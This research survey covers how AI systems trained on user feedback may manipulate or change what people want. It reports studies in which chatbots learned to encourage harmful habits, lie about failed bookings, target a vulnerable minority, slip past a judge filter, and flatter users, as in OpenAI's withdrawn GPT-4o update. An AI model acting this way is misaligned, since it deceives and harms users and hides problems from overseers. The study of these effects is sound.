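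The phrase "normatively acceptable" doesn't settle which influence is legitimate, but the proposal changes who decides. According to the paper, raters who judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful or harmless are already applying a standard, not reporting what they want for themselves. People who had not taken part in Bob's conversations could likewise judge whether the assistant had treated him acceptably. The assistant could not improve their verdict by converting Bob, though it could still try to mislead them.

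The paper also describes a design that would not require judging whether each case of influence is legitimate. An assistant that adds up rewards over time, with each reward depending on its current instructions, can gain by persuading the user to ask for something easier. In the proposed design, the assistant prefers one possible future to another only if the same instructions arrive at the same times in both, so it has no reliable tendency to steer the user towards easier instructions. According to the paper, it is unclear how to build this at scale. The design would also do little about accidental influence.

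### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran accept that somebody has to decide how much influence is acceptable, and they try to write that decision into a formula. They presented *Constructive Alignment* at an AAAI workshop in January 2026 and posted it as a preprint in July. In their framework, a system tries to improve a person's well-being within several limits, which they call meta-preferences. Despite the name, these limits are general constraints on the system, not one user's wishes.

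The limit that bears most directly on manipulation is bounded influence. It compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ is the person's preferences at step t and d is a measure of distance, the gap between the two is

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] ).

The policy is acceptable if the gap stays below a limit δ at every step and the sum of the gaps stays within a total budget B.

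The result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a tutoring program raises a pupil's interest in maths from 20 to 50 on a scale of 100. The gap is 30 if the baseline is leaving the pupil alone, but only 5 if it is a human tutor who would have raised the pupil's interest to 45. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education and minimal intervention in some other contexts. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting the person's agency may then require intervening.

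The budget and the limit can also give strange results. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but their formula measures the distance from the baseline at each step, not the change since the previous step. Here are two feeds that raise someone's interest in politics above the baseline over ten weeks.

| Feed | Weekly gap from the baseline | Largest gap | Sum of the gaps |
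|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1 in the first week, 2 in the second, and so on up to 10 | 10 | 55 |
| Sudden | 5 every week | 5 | 50 |

With a limit of 6 and a budget of 60, the sudden feed passes and the gradual one fails.

The formula also compares averages. If a feed is equally likely to push a moderate user to the far left or the far right, the user's average position on a left-to-right scale stays the same, so the gap is zero. The 2024 definition of influence compares probabilities instead, so it would cover this case.

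Kanwal and Tran describe their formulas as a sketch, and these faults look repairable. The formulas could cap the movement from week to week and compare whole distributions. But no repair to the formula would show whether a budget of 60 is too generous, or which baseline suits a therapy chatbot. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the budget, the limit and the measure of distance open, and say each choice reflects empirical assumptions and value judgements. They want designers to make these judgements openly instead of hiding them in a system's design.

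Another of their limits does separate Bob's case from Diana's. It forbids a system from increasing the factual errors on which someone's preferences depend. Promoting conspiracy theories would violate it, while honest encouragement to exercise would not. The limit works because the model represents beliefs separately from preferences, whereas a DR-MDP combines them in a single cognitive state. But somebody has to decide which beliefs are false, and the limit covers only matters of fact, so it cannot settle the case of Finley's jazz.

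### Influencing raters on purpose

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to influence the people who give feedback to choose the way a preference model assumes they do. A preference model is the formula RLHF uses to describe how people turn what they want into choices between two options. If the formula is wrong, the system may learn the wrong lesson from those choices. Researchers usually address this by looking for a formula that fits people better.

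Participants compared pairs of routes in a simple driving game. The researchers taught them the scoring, which was −1 for each move, 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. One formula assumes that people prefer the route that earned more points, and another that they prefer the route with better decisions. A route that collects a coin but heads away from the destination may therefore do well by the first formula and badly by the second.

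Showing participants the relevant totals, or training them to calculate those totals, made their answers fit whichever of the two formulas the researchers had chosen. Changing only the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" significantly moved answers towards the first formula, but asking which reflected better decision-making did not significantly move them towards the second. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the car to random places, a question designed to move answers towards a third formula significantly moved them towards the second instead.

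In most of the comparisons, the influenced answers also helped a learning algorithm find a reward function that produced good driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward function. They have good grounds, because they had taught everyone the scoring and could compare the results with it. Political and medical advice has no such scoring, so a reworded question might change what raters want, how they express it, or both, and the researchers could not easily tell which. The experiment supports deliberate influence on raters where everyone accepts a standard that the influence doesn't change, but Bob's two selves share no such standard.

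### What would count as progress

A critic could say that the formal work has taken a long time to reach a problem that had always been hard. Parfit had already used the example of a drug to show that fulfilling more desires can mean creating desires nobody wanted. Among the field's critics, Dai raises concerns close to this problem, though Soares thinks the hardest part lies elsewhere.

The formal work has still added a good deal. The 2024 paper addresses two questions that Parfit does not: how far ahead a recommender must look before it benefits from changing someone's preferences, and which self a company serves when it trains a chatbot on ratings. The paper also exposed the question of which influence is legitimate. It left that question open, as philosophers have, but did not avoid it. People can use mathematics to work out what a proposed standard of legitimacy would permit, but they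 still have to decide whether to accept it.

A rule that separated cases like Bob's and Diana's without mentioning conspiracy theories or exercise would be a real advance. Researchers could write many such pairs, ask people with very different values which changes are acceptable, and keep the pairs on which they agree. A rule such as Ammann's would have to sort pairs its author had never seen. It would then have to work on a system trained to gain as much as it could while obeying the rule, since such a system would find any gap in the definition.

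Designers may sometimes not need a complete answer. If a recommender stays within its budget when measured against a random feed, posts in date order and what users say they want to become, nobody has to decide which baseline is correct.

Researchers could also test how easily feeds change meta-preferences, the question Ashton and Franklin left open. This would mean asking people what they would like to want, randomly assigning them to different feeds for several months, and asking again. If their tastes changed but these answers barely did, asking permission would be a much stronger safeguard than it now appears.

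## Whether systems trained on user feedback learn to manipulate

The formal papers imply that a chatbot trained to win good ratings from users can raise its ratings by manipulating them. The papers do not show that ordinary training would teach a chatbot to do this, especially if it starts out refusing to give harmful advice.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate users. Carroll also led the 2022 and 2024 papers on changing preferences. Companies have good reasons to train on users' ratings, because these reflect what individual customers like and are free to collect, while annotators have to be paid.

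### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round of training, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used an algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The updated chatbot held the next round of conversations.

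There were four kinds of conversation, which the researchers divided into 28 sub-environments, such as gambling or hotel reservations.

| Conversation | Sub-environments | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | 4 | A booking that seemed to work, although the booking tool always failed | To lie about the booking, or steer the user away from making one |
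| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying smoking | 8 | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 4 | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her how to avoid being noticed. Training also greatly increased problematic behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

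Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming: getting good ratings by exploiting the rater's weaknesses instead of serving the rater well. They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting effects, such as changes in people's preferences or values. Their conversations with simulated users lasted only one or two turns, which left no time for such changes. The experiment therefore tests the weaker claim that models learn through training to exploit people, not that they learn to change what people want.

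### Finding the vulnerable 2%

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. That is plausible for the booking conversations, because users could not see that the tool had failed, but much less plausible for therapy, where many people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement they know is bad for them.

The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users gave good ratings for encouragement, and the others gave good ratings for sound advice. The chatbot could read a short profile of each user, which might describe a vulnerable user as gullible or overdependent on it, and described the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while behaving properly with almost everyone else.

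Some invented ratings show why this pays.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98% | Rating from the vulnerable 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 8 | 4 | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 8 | 9 | 8.02 |

Targeting produces the highest average rating, but only by 0.10. A company that watched this average would see a slight improvement and have no reason to suspect a problem.

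Because the word "gullible" in a profile could reveal which users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, with half the users vulnerable. In one version, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. They suggest that a safety-trained model may be especially careful with someone it has been told is gullible.

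In another version, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they responded during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Its mistakes therefore exposed some people to harmful behaviour that they would never have rewarded.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

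One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training, using examples of good and bad replies from two public collections. This did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The other approach was to have a language model judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions. Two used a yes-or-no verdict, one based on a general instruction and the other on a written set of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and rejected anything above 2. In the fourth, the chatbot also trained on the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best.

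Filtering conversations with a judge failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned to be harmful from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of making them instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The judge often missed this, even though its instructions said that users could not see the tool and that hiding an error from them was deceptive.

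This is close to what Soares and colleagues argued in 2015, that a system penalised for manipulation would look for methods of manipulation that the penalty's definition missed. The chatbot did not have to search deliberately, because training rewarded whichever replies pleased users and got past the judge, and steering people away from a booking did both.

Standard tests would not have given much warning. After training, the chatbots often scored about the same as before on public tests for flattery and toxic language, and the one trained with a user group that was 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. Chatbots trained with added safety data scored better on these tests but still gave harmful therapy advice. To catch the problem, a company would have to examine conversations like those in its training data, including conversations with the few users whom the chatbot treats differently.

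Williams and colleagues also asked one trained chatbot to write private notes before replying, which it had not done in training. In the notes, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and often showed a willingness to deceive people for their own good. The notes may not be evidence of intent, because language models' written reasoning does not always reflect what produces their answers, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked the chatbot to question its own motives.

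### The limits of simulated users

The ratings in these experiments came from language models following instructions, so the results cannot show how often real people would reward such replies. Some of the set-up was also openly artificial. The booking tool failed every time, and trying something dangerous reliably led to a good experience.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what can happen, and that the result needs only a small minority of users to give such ratings. This is a good defence of the result on targeting. People do sometimes reward flattery, and they often rate an answer before they know whether it was good advice. Williams and colleagues also cite a study from about the same time in which language models trained with RLHF learned to mislead real human raters about whether answers were correct, though in lower-stakes tasks.

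The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of the horizon, which is central to the formal papers. The researchers found no significant increase in harm when they trained over conversations of up to ten turns rather than one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the result does not support the theory that longer horizons make influence more rewarding.

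The models are also weak by the standards of late 2026. A more capable chatbot might retain its safety training better, or it might find subtler ways to please vulnerable users. Repeating the experiment with current models would test this, and Williams and colleagues have published their code.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. Within two days it was clear that the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

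ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards them. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse.

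Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

This case closely resembles the simulations. After OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up ratings, its chatbot encouraged people when it should not have, and neither standard tests nor users' reactions revealed the problem. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. There is also no sign that the update targeted vulnerable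 people in particular.

OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This could well reduce flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But Carroll and colleagues had warned the year before that rewarding a system over a longer period can discourage one kind of influence while making slower kinds worthwhile. A chatbot rewarded for satisfaction over several months could earn more reward by making people depend on it, as long as they stayed satisfied.

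### Meta's warning about user signals

Meta reported a similar difficulty with ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind the AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The explicit aim was to increase engagement.

The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. The researchers also trained models to predict how users would react to a reply, such as whether they would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. They concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning because a chatbot could exploit several biases in them.

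- Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and waited for the final answer, so the model favoured wordy answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night. Nie and colleagues say this reproduced the sycophancy problem OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
- The proportion of positive reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. The model could therefore predict reactions by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the quality of the reply.
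- The model paid too much attention to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Meta still used predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation to help rank candidate replies, and the best candidates became examples for later training. This lets users' reactions shape the chatbot but gives it less opportunity to find replies that exploit a faulty prediction.

Meta optimised the twelfth version too far. On conversations from real users, its reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On internal test conversations, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta tried the new version on the public, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%.

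Seven of the eight versions that Meta released to the public increased engagement in week-long randomised tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which is how much active users used them. These results show that training can change how much people use a chatbot, but not why, since a more enjoyable character could produce the same gains as a manipulative one.

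Meta trained its chatbot on one reply at a time, so the training itself was myopic. But the company also compared successive versions by their engagement over a week. Krueger and colleagues had found that selecting among myopic learners in this way can restore an incentive to change users. The effect may be slight in Meta's case, because Meta tested only a handful of versions, while Krueger's simulations repeated the selection many times.

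### Kuaishou's use of watching time

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that training on real user feedback avoids reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. The recommender it describes serves Kuaishou's main app and a lighter version of the app, which together have 400 million daily users.

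The reward depends on how long a user watches a video compared with their own history. Watching 40 seconds of a one-minute video scores high if the user usually leaves videos of that length after 10 seconds, and low if they usually finish them. Training counts the best-scoring quarter of each batch as +1 and any video the user marks "dislike" as −1, and ignores the rest.

Meta and Kuaishou disagree less than they seem to. Meta's warning concerned models that predict users' reactions, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in those predictions. Kuaishou used the reactions themselves, so its recommender had no prediction errors to exploit. But using real reactions doesn't solve the problem in the formal papers. A recommender can still make someone easier to entertain without exploiting any measurement error, because the person really does watch for longer. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew the same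 distinction between tampering with a reward and tampering with a user.

Kuaishou's formula may weaken this incentive by accident. If a recommender got someone to watch every video for longer, those longer times would gradually become part of the history used for comparison, and the same watching time would no longer score highly. The team introduced the comparison to correct for video length and does not report whether it affected users' tastes.

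In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, the new system increased time spent in the main app by 0.467% and in the lighter app by 0.741%. For someone who spends an hour a day in the main app, the gain is about 17 seconds a day. Some of the gain came from the new system's different architecture. In a separate test where both recommenders had the new architecture, the one trained on real feedback raised time in the main app by 0.299%, and the one trained on a reward model raised it by 0.269%. The difference is far too small to suggest that the system trained on real feedback had learned a powerful way to influence people, at least within the test.

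When the team sent all of a test group's requests to the new system, views of new videos with little history fell as a side effect, by 44.7% in the main app and 36.7% in the lighter one. The team called this a critical challenge. A recommender can thus greatly change what people see while barely changing how long they stay.

The reward still scores each video separately. The OneRec Team wants future versions to optimise long-term value directly, which would lengthen the recommender's horizon.

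### How people rated risky conversations with Claude

None of these companies reported whether users gave higher ratings to conversations that might undermine their judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, ICML 2026 poster) examined this for Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. So that they did not need to read private messages, they used one language model to screen out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model to classify the rest. They looked for three kinds of what they call "disempowerment potential".

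| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Severe cases per 100,000 conversations | Conversations per 100,000 with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted view of reality | The chatbot confirms delusions or makes up information | 76 | 48 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to the chatbot | About 48 | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | About 17 | 18 |

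Anthropic reported that milder cases were much more common, with each kind occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Value-judgement distortion is the closest of the three to preference manipulation. In a typical case, a user repeatedly asked whether they or their partner was in the wrong. Claude called the partner toxic or manipulative and told the user what to do, without helping them work out what they valued in a relationship. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

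However, the category measures only a risk and doesn't show whether anyone's values changed. A person who asks for a moral verdict may already agree with it or may ignore it. The researchers could see only one conversation at a time, so they would miss someone who gradually adopted Claude's values or regretted its advice a month later. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe.

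Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted or judged against their own values received a lower share, probably because the signs of this often included regret.

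This supports an important assumption of the simulations, that real people sometimes reward replies that may be bad for them. But it does not show that they preferred the risky replies to safer ones, since nobody saw both. Someone who brings a painful personal problem to a chatbot may be grateful for any sympathetic answer. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users.

It also does not show that training made Claude behave this way. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the replies that this model scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it did not reproduce the tendency in users' raw ratings,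 but it did not correct the problem either.

### Prediction or hindsight

The formal work came before OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April 2025. Krueger and colleagues raised the problem with human feedback in 2020. Carroll and colleagues' paper on changing preferences and Williams and colleagues' experiments both appeared in 2024.

However, flattery was predictable without a formal model. Researchers had observed sycophancy in language models by 2022, and it is common knowledge that people like to hear they are right. A theory gets more credit for predictions that common sense would not have made. The formal papers make some, such as that a longer horizon can create an incentive to change people's preferences, or that selecting among myopic systems can restore that incentive. OpenAI's accounts do not test these predictions, because they describe what ChatGPT said to people, not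 whether those people's preferences changed.

The withdrawn update is therefore consistent with the theory but confirms little that is distinctive about it. Carroll and colleagues also did not estimate how much weight on user ratings would be too much, which is what OpenAI most needed to know.

The experiment on vulnerable users gives the formal work better support. The theory implies that a system will treat people differently if it can tell them apart and they reward different things. In the experiment, a simple training method found this strategy even though only 2% of users rewarded it and the model's safety training worked against it, which was far from obvious in advance. So far, the evidence comes from simulations.

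OpenAI, Meta and Kuaishou do not report using any of the remedies in the formal papers. OpenAI restored the old model, added tests for sycophancy and promised to take its testers' doubts more seriously. Meta relied mainly on trained annotators and limited how far it optimised its reward. Neither OpenAI nor Meta penalised changes in users' preferences or scored its chatbot by what users would have wanted without its influence.

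Some of Meta's choices still have similar effects. Training on one reply at a time is a form of myopia, though Meta chose it to avoid simulating whole conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that annotators are also harder to target than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. These choices probably reduce the incentive to manipulate individual users, but the companies made them for practical reasons, without using the theory.

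A developer could settle much of this by training several copies of a current chatbot that differ only in how they use ratings. One would ignore them, another would maximise the rating of each reply, and a third would maximise ratings over a whole conversation. A fourth could use a remedy from the formal papers, such as scoring each reply by a prediction of how the user would have rated it before the conversation began. People who took no part in the conversations would then judge the replies.

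The developer could also send each chatbot the same message with different user profiles attached, as Williams and colleagues did, and check whether its advice got worse for users who seemed easy to please. Before the test, researchers should publish which versions they expect to manipulate people and how much. If the copy trained on whole conversations was more manipulative than the one trained on single replies, and the remedy removed most of the difference, the formal work would have predicted something that OpenAI's testers could not have guessed.

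## Whether such systems change what people want

The formal papers assume that AI systems can change what people want, not just exploit their weaknesses. Evidence from real people is hard to find because most experiments measure beliefs or choices rather than preferences.

Suppose someone buys a bicycle after talking to an AI assistant. The assistant may have convinced them that the bicycle is well made, they may have followed its suggestion without much thought, or they may have come to love cycling. Their preferences have changed only in the last case. The DR-MDP combines beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state, so evidence about either bears on that model, but a changed belief doesn't show that a person wants something different.

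AI advice can change people's choices with little effect on their beliefs. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged.

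Experts go along with advice too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent on four decisions. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible methods the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's favoured method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. These effects on choices are large, but they provide almost no evidence about preferences.

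### A chatbot that seeks relationships

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring what people want. The researchers had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot came in five randomly assigned versions, which differed in how strongly it sought a relationship through humour, claims of feelings and signs of personal interest. The researchers set the strength with a steering vector, a pattern they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity.

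Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it, and in this study the two diverged. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions steered the other way. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because people found the first kind less engaging than before and the second kind more engaging. Over the same weeks, people became sadder about conversations ending, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

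At the end of the month, people who had used a relationship-seeking version expressed a stronger desire for future AI companionship, by 5.83 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). In a separate trial of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, Kirk and colleagues found no significant effect on this desire a month later. A month of conversations with the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible benefit for users' emotional or social health.

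This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot's behavior can change what people want. But the comparison was with versions that kept their distance, so some of the 5.83 points may come from the distant versions putting people off. The desire was also self-reported. When participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, 44% did, with no significant difference between the relationship-seeking and distant versions.

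Kirk and colleagues also classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Chance overlap could account for that figure, because liking fell for about 41% of participants and wanting rose for about 68%, so about 28% would show both changes if the two were unrelated. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. For people who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more in every 11.

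The chatbot in this trial was not trained to keep people coming back, but the results suggest what such training might do. Ratings from a single session overstate how much people will go on enjoying a warm chatbot, so training on them would favour warmth more than training on ratings collected over several months. If a company rewarded return visits, a longer horizon might favour warmth more, because people in the trial came to want the chatbot more as they liked it less. The formal papers concentrate on the length of the horizon, but its effect here depends on whether the company measures ratings or return visits.

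### Assistants with hidden objectives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate manipulation on 233 people. Each participant considered three hypothetical problems, either about purchases or emotional difficulties such as a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

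One assistant was neutral and tried to help. A second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Problem | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% |
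| Financial | Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden objective and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives somewhat different figures for the financial decisions, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden objective, but the gap is large in either case. The tactics added little to how often people switched, so an assistant may not need them to manipulate people.

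People's ratings changed as well as their choices. Compared with the neutral group, they rated the option that the assistant was promoting 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower. Sabour and colleagues call these shifts in preference, but a change in belief would produce the same ratings. If an assistant says that a dubious product is excellent value, a person may rate it higher while still wanting a good product at a fair price. People also gave the second ratings straight after the conversation, with nothing at stake, so the ratings don't show whether any change would last.

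### Eight weeks of covert argument

A longer trial, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found much less change in people's views. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

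Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people outside an experiment don't have to sit through a chatbot's argument.

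The trial does not show that covert argument is weak in itself, because the covert chatbot could argue only when its topic came up, while the open one had a whole conversation about it. A chatbot could do more damage on a subject that its users raise every day, such as their relationships. Still, the result counts against the view that small nudges accumulate quickly. It may also help explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no sign of comparable effects outside studies, even though AI systems now out-argue champion debaters in them.

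Support for a policy combines a belief about what the policy will do with a preference about the result, and a single attitude score cannot separate the two. Experiments on conspiracy theories are clearer because they concern beliefs. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the rise, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theories.

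Persuasion also fades without correction. In an experiment on British political issues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of one conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the 21-point shift faded at that rate, about 8 points would remain after a month, still far more than eight weeks of covert argument achieved.

### A sleep reminder that increased viewing

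Recommenders can also have lasting effects because people's reactions change what the recommender learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a large short-video platform that tried to get its users to go to bed. For a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a randomly chosen group of users more videos of celebrities encouraging people to sleep.

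Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, compared with users who did not get the boost. Engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected a mistake in the recommender's estimates. Suppose the recommender estimates that a user will finish 5% of celebrity videos, when the true figure is 20%. It will rarely show that user celebrity videos, so it will collect too little evidence to correct the estimate. The campaign put such videos into the feed, many users watched them, and the recommender learned to show more like them. Records of what appeared in people's feeds after the campaign fit this account.

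On this explanation, the algorithm discovered a taste that users already had. But watching more celebrity videos might also have made people fonder of them, and viewing would rise in either case. To find out which happened, the platform could give both groups an identical feed after the campaign. The groups started out alike, so if the people who had seen the reminders still chose more celebrity videos, the campaign must have changed the people and not just the recommender.

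This makes it harder to use engagement records as evidence that preferences have changed. A researcher who saw only that users watched more celebrity videos each week could easily conclude that the feed was creating their taste for them.

### Why experiments on social media feeds disagree

In the best-known experiments on feeds and politics, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with posts in date order during the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Later experiments did find effects, and several differences in design help explain why.

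In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users in the United States to the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 of them completed the study (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

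The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. The Meta researchers had only switched the algorithm off, so they could have missed an effect that happened years earlier. The ranked-feed result has limited generality because only 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may respond differently from other people.

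The results also depend on which outcomes a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other side, which were among the main outcomes in earlier studies. They did find changes in other opinions, including which problems people thought should have priority, which is close to a preference. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks.

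Experiments also differ in what replaces the usual feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The rankings favoured material such as constructive posts or reliable news. Across 9,386 people, they reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. A feed sorted by date might not have had these effects, because it does not select for constructive posts.

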